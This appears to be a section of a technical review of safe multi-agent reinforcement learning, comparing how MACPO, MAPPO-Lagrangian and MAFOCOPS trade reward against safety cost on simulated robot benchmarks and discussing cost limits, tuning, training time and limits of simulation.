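Here $L_P$ measures how strongly an agent's movements depend on the distribution of the population, and $L_Q$ measures how strongly its policy does. With $\gamma=0.99$, $L_Q$ must be below about 0.01 even if $L_P$ is zero. Moving the entire fleet from one zone to another could then change an agent's action probabilities by at most about 0.02 in total, so a taxi following such a policy would hardly respond to congestion. The approximation may still be good when this condition fails, but the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

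Mondal and colleagues solve the problem for infinitely many agents with a policy gradient method and a Lagrange multiplier. Their bound on the number of samples grows with the inverse sixth power of the error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64.

No agent has to observe the team's total cost in this approach, because the average cost follows from the population's distribution and the policy. But each agent's policy also takes that distribution as an input. A taxi company can broadcast the number of taxis in each zone, while robots with only local sensors would have to estimate the distribution from messages. The approximation treats all agents with the same state and policy as interchangeable, so it doesn't suit a small team with fixed roles.

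### Policies that work for any team size

A mean-field policy can control a fleet of any size because its input is a distribution. A graph neural network gives similar flexibility to agents that use local observations. Each agent turns its observation into a list of numbers and sends the list to its neighbours. The receiver transforms every message with the same small network, combines the results into a list of fixed length, and uses that list to choose an action. With two rounds of messages, information can travel two links. The number of parameters doesn't depend on the number of agents, so a policy trained with four robots can run on forty without changes.

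The way the network combines messages affects safety. If it averages them, an agent cannot distinguish one nearby robot from ten at the same distance. Summing them preserves this difference, but in a crowd the sum can be larger than any value that occurred in training. The agents also need working communication after training, unless they can measure everything they need about their neighbours themselves.

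A policy that can run on a larger team may still exceed the original cost limit. Four robots form 6 pairs, and forty form 780. If all forty work in the original room and every pair collides as often as before, the total cost is 130 times as high and each robot's cost is 13 times as high. If the room grows in proportion to the team, each robot has about as many close neighbours as before, so its own cost should change little, but the team's total still rises about tenfold. A per-agent limit therefore has a better chance of holding in the larger team than a fixed limit on the total. If training has ended, the multiplier can't correct the excess, because the policy no longer changes.

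## What the experiments show about reward, safety and computing cost

Most tests of MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian use small teams, and the agents are usually parts of one robot. When Gu and colleagues introduced the two algorithms, there was no public benchmark for safe multi-agent learning, so they built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which has running robots in a physics simulator, and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, which has robot arms.

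### Several agents in one robot

In the MuJoCo tasks, a label such as "4x2 Ant" means that four agents each control two joints of a four-legged robot, so 2x4 Ant has two agents with four joints each. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with six joints, and ManyAgent Ant is a longer robot made of linked Ant bodies. Gu and colleagues justify dividing a robot among agents by pointing to modular robots, which engineers assemble from parts to suit the task. They also argue that separate controllers help when communication between the joints of an arm is limited or fails.

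The Ant robots incur a cost of 1 at every step when they are too close to a wall or have toppled over. HalfCheetah runs in a corridor with moving bombs and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it is within 9 metres of one. Touching the corridor's walls incurs no cost. The robot arms lift a block, stack blocks or put a peg into a hole. In the lifting and stacking tasks, the cost is 1 when the gripper is within 2 centimetres of the table.

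Zhao and colleagues also used Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, in which agents control two robotic hands in a simulator that runs on graphics processors. In one task, the first hand passes an object to the second. In the other, the hands rotate two objects around each other. The cost is 1 when one finger bends beyond a set range.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes similar hand tasks, but its scores for team algorithms come from eight tasks with a speed limit. In these tasks, each robot earns more reward by moving faster but incurs a cost when it exceeds the limit.

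In the running tasks, these costs describe the robot as a whole, and Gu and colleagues' cost formulas don't distinguish between agents. Each agent's limit therefore applies to the same cost value, so the experiments test a shared constraint. Zhao and colleagues report that they couldn't test their method with several limits at once because these benchmarks return only one type of cost.

None of the running tasks includes the two-car junction problem, where each agent is safe until it meets the other. The peg task comes closest. In one version, each agent controls a whole arm, with the peg on one arm and the hole on the other, and the cost depends on their relative positions.

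### Limits that differ by a factor of 250

Gu and colleagues chose very strict limits for most tasks. Zhao and colleagues set theirs at half the safety cost that ordinary algorithms reached after a million steps. For the hand tasks, they set the limit at a quarter of the safety cost reached after a tenth of the training.

| Task | Limit in Gu and colleagues | Limit in Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
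| Ant | 0.2 | 50 (70 with eight agents) |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 30 |
| ManyAgent Ant, 2x3, 3x2 and 6x1 | 1 | 25 |
| ManyAgent Ant, 2x4, 4x2 and 8x1 | – | 80 |
| Two arms, peg in hole | 30 | – |
| Two hands, passing an object | – | 15 |
| Two hands, rotating objects | – | 110 |

If these limits count unsafe steps per episode, a limit of 0.2 allows an average of one unsafe step every five episodes, while a limit of 50 lets the robot spend 5% of a 1,000-step episode too close to the wall. The same algorithm can therefore appear safe in both papers but behave quite differently.

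(Zhao and colleagues' formulas for the MuJoCo costs have 0 and 1 swapped, so that the robot pays for staying safe. Their text describes the costs correctly.)

### What the original experiments found

Gu and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds and published learning curves. The policies started out unsafe, but both methods soon cut the cost to zero or nearly zero on the running robots and the peg task. The algorithms without constraints (MAPPO, HAPPO and independent PPO) kept breaking the limits.

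MACPO's cost fell more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward. On the Ant tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian earned more than unconstrained MAPPO, which seems odd because a constraint can only rule policies out. An Ant incurs a cost for toppling over, so the constraint may have helped it learn to stay upright, which it must do to run.

Another possible reason is that the two algorithms differ in more than the constraint. MAPPO-Lagrangian updates its agents one after another, as HAPPO does, while MAPPO doesn't. HAPPO is therefore the better comparison for measuring how much reward is lost to the safety constraint. Neither constrained method earned more reward than HAPPO on any task.

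### Eight tasks with a speed limit

Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions of the algorithms and tested them with a cost limit of 25. The table gives average reward, then average cost, rounded to whole numbers except for small values.

| Task | MAPPO | HAPPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2x4 | 4,260 / 894 | 5,369 / 978 | 2,423 / 0 | 2,169 / 3.4 |
| Ant, 4x2 | 4,309 / 950 | 4,614 / 859 | 2,171 / 0 | 2,172 / 0.2 |
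| HalfCheetah, 2x3 | 5,058 / 976 | 5,606 / 943 | 1,751 / 0.3 | 2,470 / 32.1 |
| HalfCheetah, 6x1 | 5,062 / 981 | 5,541 / 944 | 1,439 / 0.6 | 1,831 / 9.3 |
| Hopper, 3x1 | 2,115 / 565 | 2,208 / 551 | 1,002 / 0 | 461 / 25.8 |
| Humanoid, 9 and 8 joints | 975 / 159 | 2,718 / 430 | 527 / 21.0 | 512 / 32.5 |
| Swimmer, 2x1 | 39.9 / 102 | 52.0 / 267 | 27.9 / 59.7 | −4.0 / 20.8 |
| Walker, 2x3 | 2,691 / 575 | 4,183 / 842 | 1,619 / 0.3 | 714 / 30.2 |

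MACPO exceeded the limit on four tasks and MAPPO-Lagrangian on one, but MAPPO-Lagrangian's violation was the largest. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms kept their average cost within the limit on speed-limit tasks, but their table contradicts this. They also leave the Swimmer out of their normalised comparison of team algorithms, which excludes MAPPO-Lagrangian's only violation.

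MACPO's violations were fairly small, between 3% and 30% above the limit. A policy that settles exactly at the limit will have a measured cost slightly above it about half the time, so some of these violations may be noise. Even so, MACPO did worse than MAPPO-Lagrangian on the Hopper, Humanoid and Walker tasks, with both a higher cost and a lower reward.

MAPPO-Lagrangian, by contrast, is too cautious. On six tasks its cost was below 1, so it used almost none of the cost budget. On the seven tasks where it stayed within the budget, it earned 28% to 60% of MAPPO's reward, and it could presumably have earned more if the agents had moved closer to the speed limit.

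Both methods met the limit on only three tasks, and neither clearly earned more reward across them. MAPPO-Lagrangian earned 12% more on 2x4 Ant, MACPO earned 27% more on 6x1 HalfCheetah, and they tied on 4x2 Ant.

### Looser limits and robotic hands

Zhao and colleagues reran both methods as baselines for MAFOCOPS, with five seeds and 10 million steps of experience on the running robots. All three constrained methods met the looser limits, and MAFOCOPS performed best overall. MAPPO-Lagrangian performed much like MAPPO except on HalfCheetah.

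On the robotic hands, MAPPO-Lagrangian took longer to become safe. In the rotation task, its safety cost fell suddenly, and it lost much of its reward at the same time. MACPO's reward stayed fairly stable but ended below MAFOCOPS's.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) reports a very different result for a six-agent version of the rotation task. Under normal conditions, MAPPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 619 with no cost, while MACPO earned 526 with a cost of 66.

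| Comparison | Limits | Seeds | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, running robots and peg task | 0.2 to 30 | 5 | Both at or near zero | MAPPO-Lagrangian usually higher |
| Ji and colleagues, speed limits | 25 | several | MAPPO-Lagrangian over on 1 task of 8, MACPO on 4 | MAPPO-Lagrangian higher on 5, MACPO on 2, one tie |
| Zhao and colleagues, running robots | 25 to 80 | 5 | Both within the limits | MAFOCOPS best overall |
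| Zhao and colleagues, hands | 15 and 110 | 5 | MAPPO-Lagrangian slow to become safe | MAFOCOPS better than MACPO |
| Zhu and colleagues, hands | – | – | MAPPO-Lagrangian 0, MACPO 66 | MAPPO-Lagrangian higher |

These comparisons are not fully independent. Yaodong Yang co-wrote the papers by Gu, Ji and Zhao, as well as *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. The version of MAPPO-Lagrangian in that last paper came close to or exceeded the original on some tasks. Zhao and colleagues also ran their experiments in Gu and colleagues' code. Results from other groups are mixed. In SafeDiSTL's tests, for example, MACPO never delivered the load in the transport task but was the only method that never exceeded the limit in the traffic task.

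### Why the rankings change

How much reward a safe policy gives up depends partly on how closely reward and safety cost are linked. In a corridor, a robot can run fast and still keep away from the walls, so it can be safe without giving up much reward. Averaged over four such tasks, MAFOCOPS kept about 85% of HAPPO's reward with a tenth of its safety cost. Under a speed limit, running faster earns more reward but also breaks the limit, so every safe policy has to give up a lot of reward.

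Ji and colleagues set a cost limit of 25, which was between 3% and 25% of the cost that MAPPO incurred on their tasks. A team that has to cut its cost by more than 90% needs a much stronger penalty than one that has to halve it.

The strength of that penalty depends heavily on settings that the papers label differently. Gu and colleagues list a coefficient of 0.78 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, which they don't define, and a learning rate of 0.001 for the multiplier. Ji and colleagues list 0.78 as the learning rate and 0.00001 as the multiplier's starting value. If the learning rate were 0.78, a team whose cost was 25 below its limit would lose its penalty almost at once and speed up again. Costs that stay near zero fit better with a multiplier that starts at 0.78 and barely changes, so Ji and colleagues may have swapped the two labels.

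Zhao and colleagues found MAPPO-Lagrangian very sensitive to the coefficient and chose a different value for each type of task, between 0.38 and 0.59 for the running robots. For the hands, they used 0.14 and 0.68, with what appear to be learning rates of 0.0000001 and 0.0000009. At the lower rate, a team 100 above its limit would need 10,000 standard updates to raise its multiplier by 0.1, so in practice the method applies a fixed penalty chosen by hand.

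Zhao and colleagues conclude from the hand tasks that a bound on the worst-case violation is important, because MACPO and MAFOCOPS have such a bound and MAPPO-Lagrangian doesn't. But the bound relies on MACPO's faulty cost lemma, and a multiplier that hardly changes could also explain why MAPPO-Lagrangian took so long to become safe.

MAPPO-Lagrangian had a tuning advantage of its own in the comparison of final scores. It got a separate coefficient for each type of task, while MACPO and MAFOCOPS used one group of settings for all the running robots and another for the hands. This also shows how much tuning a user may have to do before MAPPO-Lagrangian performs well.

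Different implementations of the same algorithm can give very different results. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO, the single-agent method behind MACPO. On the Humanoid speed-limit task, all three kept the cost within the limit, but their rewards were 71%, 36% and 5% of PPO's. The gap between MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian is smaller than this spread on most of the eight team tasks. A ranking based on one implementation of each method may therefore reflect differences in implementation more than differences between the methods.

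### Training time and memory

Zhao and colleagues measured how many steps of experience MACPO and MAFOCOPS processed per second on the same graphics processor. The table shows their speeds for Ant and the training time for 10 million steps, calculated from those speeds.

| Ant task | MACPO, steps per second | MACPO, hours | MAFOCOPS, steps per second | MAFOCOPS, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents (2x4) | 218 | 12.7 | 270 | 10.3 |
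| 4 agents (4x2) | 130 | 21.4 | 160 | 17.4 |
| 8 agents (8x1) | 73 | 38.1 | 115 | 24.2 |

The robot has eight joints in every row, so the slowdown comes from dividing the joints among more agents. MACPO takes about 1.5 milliseconds per step for each agent, plus a fixed 1.5 milliseconds. We would expect the time to grow in proportion to the number of agents when they update one after another.

MAFOCOPS was 9% to 58% faster than MACPO on the 13 tasks that Zhao and colleagues timed, with the largest gains for eight agents. It avoids MACPO's second derivatives but still updates agents one after another, so it also slows down as the team grows. Running five seeds of MACPO one at a time on the eight-agent Ant task takes about 190 hours, which may be one reason why so many results in this field come from three to five seeds.

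Memory matters much less at this scale. MACPO used 17 to 66 MiB. MAFOCOPS used at most 13 MiB less, and on two of the two-agent tasks it used slightly more. These amounts are tiny for a modern graphics processor, although MACPO's memory use would grow with larger networks and teams.

Zhao and colleagues didn't include MAPPO-Lagrangian in these measurements. It should be faster than MACPO because it also avoids second derivatives, but searching for a good coefficient could easily take up the time saved. If a user has to try five values, the total training time is five times as long.

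Adding agents slows training but doesn't always make a task harder to learn. When fewer agents share a robot, each has to control more joints. Zhao and colleagues found no consistent relation between the number of agents and performance, although MACPO performed worse on ManyAgent Ant with six agents.

### What an average cost leaves out

All these comparisons measure safety mainly by average cost, which doesn't show how many episodes contained a violation. If each unsafe step is a collision that might break the robot, the share of episodes without a violation is more informative.

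A policy can also average zero violations in testing and still break the rule occasionally. For example, a policy that breaks the rule in one episode out of 50 has a 55% chance of completing 30 test episodes without a violation. Ji and colleagues based each score on ten rounds of evaluation with several seeds, which is enough to detect frequent violations but not rare ones.

Zhao and colleagues plot the median of five seeds, with a band from the 25th to the 75th percentile. This makes their curves less sensitive to outliers, which is reasonable for reward but can hide safety problems. Two of the five runs could be far above the limit without changing the median, and the worst run lies outside the band. Bad runs matter in practice because a company that trains a robot only once could get one of them.

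Cost also seems more sensitive to settings than reward. When Zhao and colleagues raised the cap on MAFOCOPS's multiplier from 1 to 2 on 2x4 Ant, the algorithm's reward fell by 13%, while its cost rose from 7% to 22% of HAPPO's. A higher cap should allow a stronger penalty and a lower cost, so much of this change may be chance. It's still a reason to be careful with small differences in cost between algorithms.

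### Violations during training

The final cost doesn't show how much damage a team does while it learns. Gu and colleagues' agents start with unsafe policies. Their cost falls quickly during training, but a real robot would have to survive the unsafe steps taken before it falls.

Even a team that meets the limit throughout training can take many unsafe steps. Ten million training steps make 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, so a team that stays exactly at Zhao and colleagues' Ant limit of 50 unsafe steps per episode takes 500,000 unsafe steps in total. These do no damage in simulation, but no physical robot could hit a wall that often.

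In Ji and colleagues' single-agent tests, PPO-Lagrangian's cost spent more of training both far above and far below the limit than CPO's did. Adding PID control to the multiplier reduced the time far above it. The comparison with CPO agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that MACPO's cost falls more steadily than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. MACPO may therefore have an advantage when violations during training matter, even where its final results are worse.

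### From simulation to real robots

All the experiments compared in this section took place in simulation. Gu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues leave tests on physical systems to future work. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to complex real-world applications, and add that their benchmark doesn't cover constraints for robots that work alongside people.

Dividing one simulated robot among several agents also avoids many problems of a real team. The agents act at the same moment and none drops out, whereas separate robots have clocks that drift and sensors that give conflicting positions for a neighbour. A policy that keeps a simulated Ant 1.8 metres from a wall therefore gives little indication of how two forklifts would behave at a blind corner.

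Training within a cost limit doesn't guarantee safety under deliberate interference either. Zhu and colleagues found that such interference can substantially raise a trained team's safety cost while leaving its reward almost unchanged.
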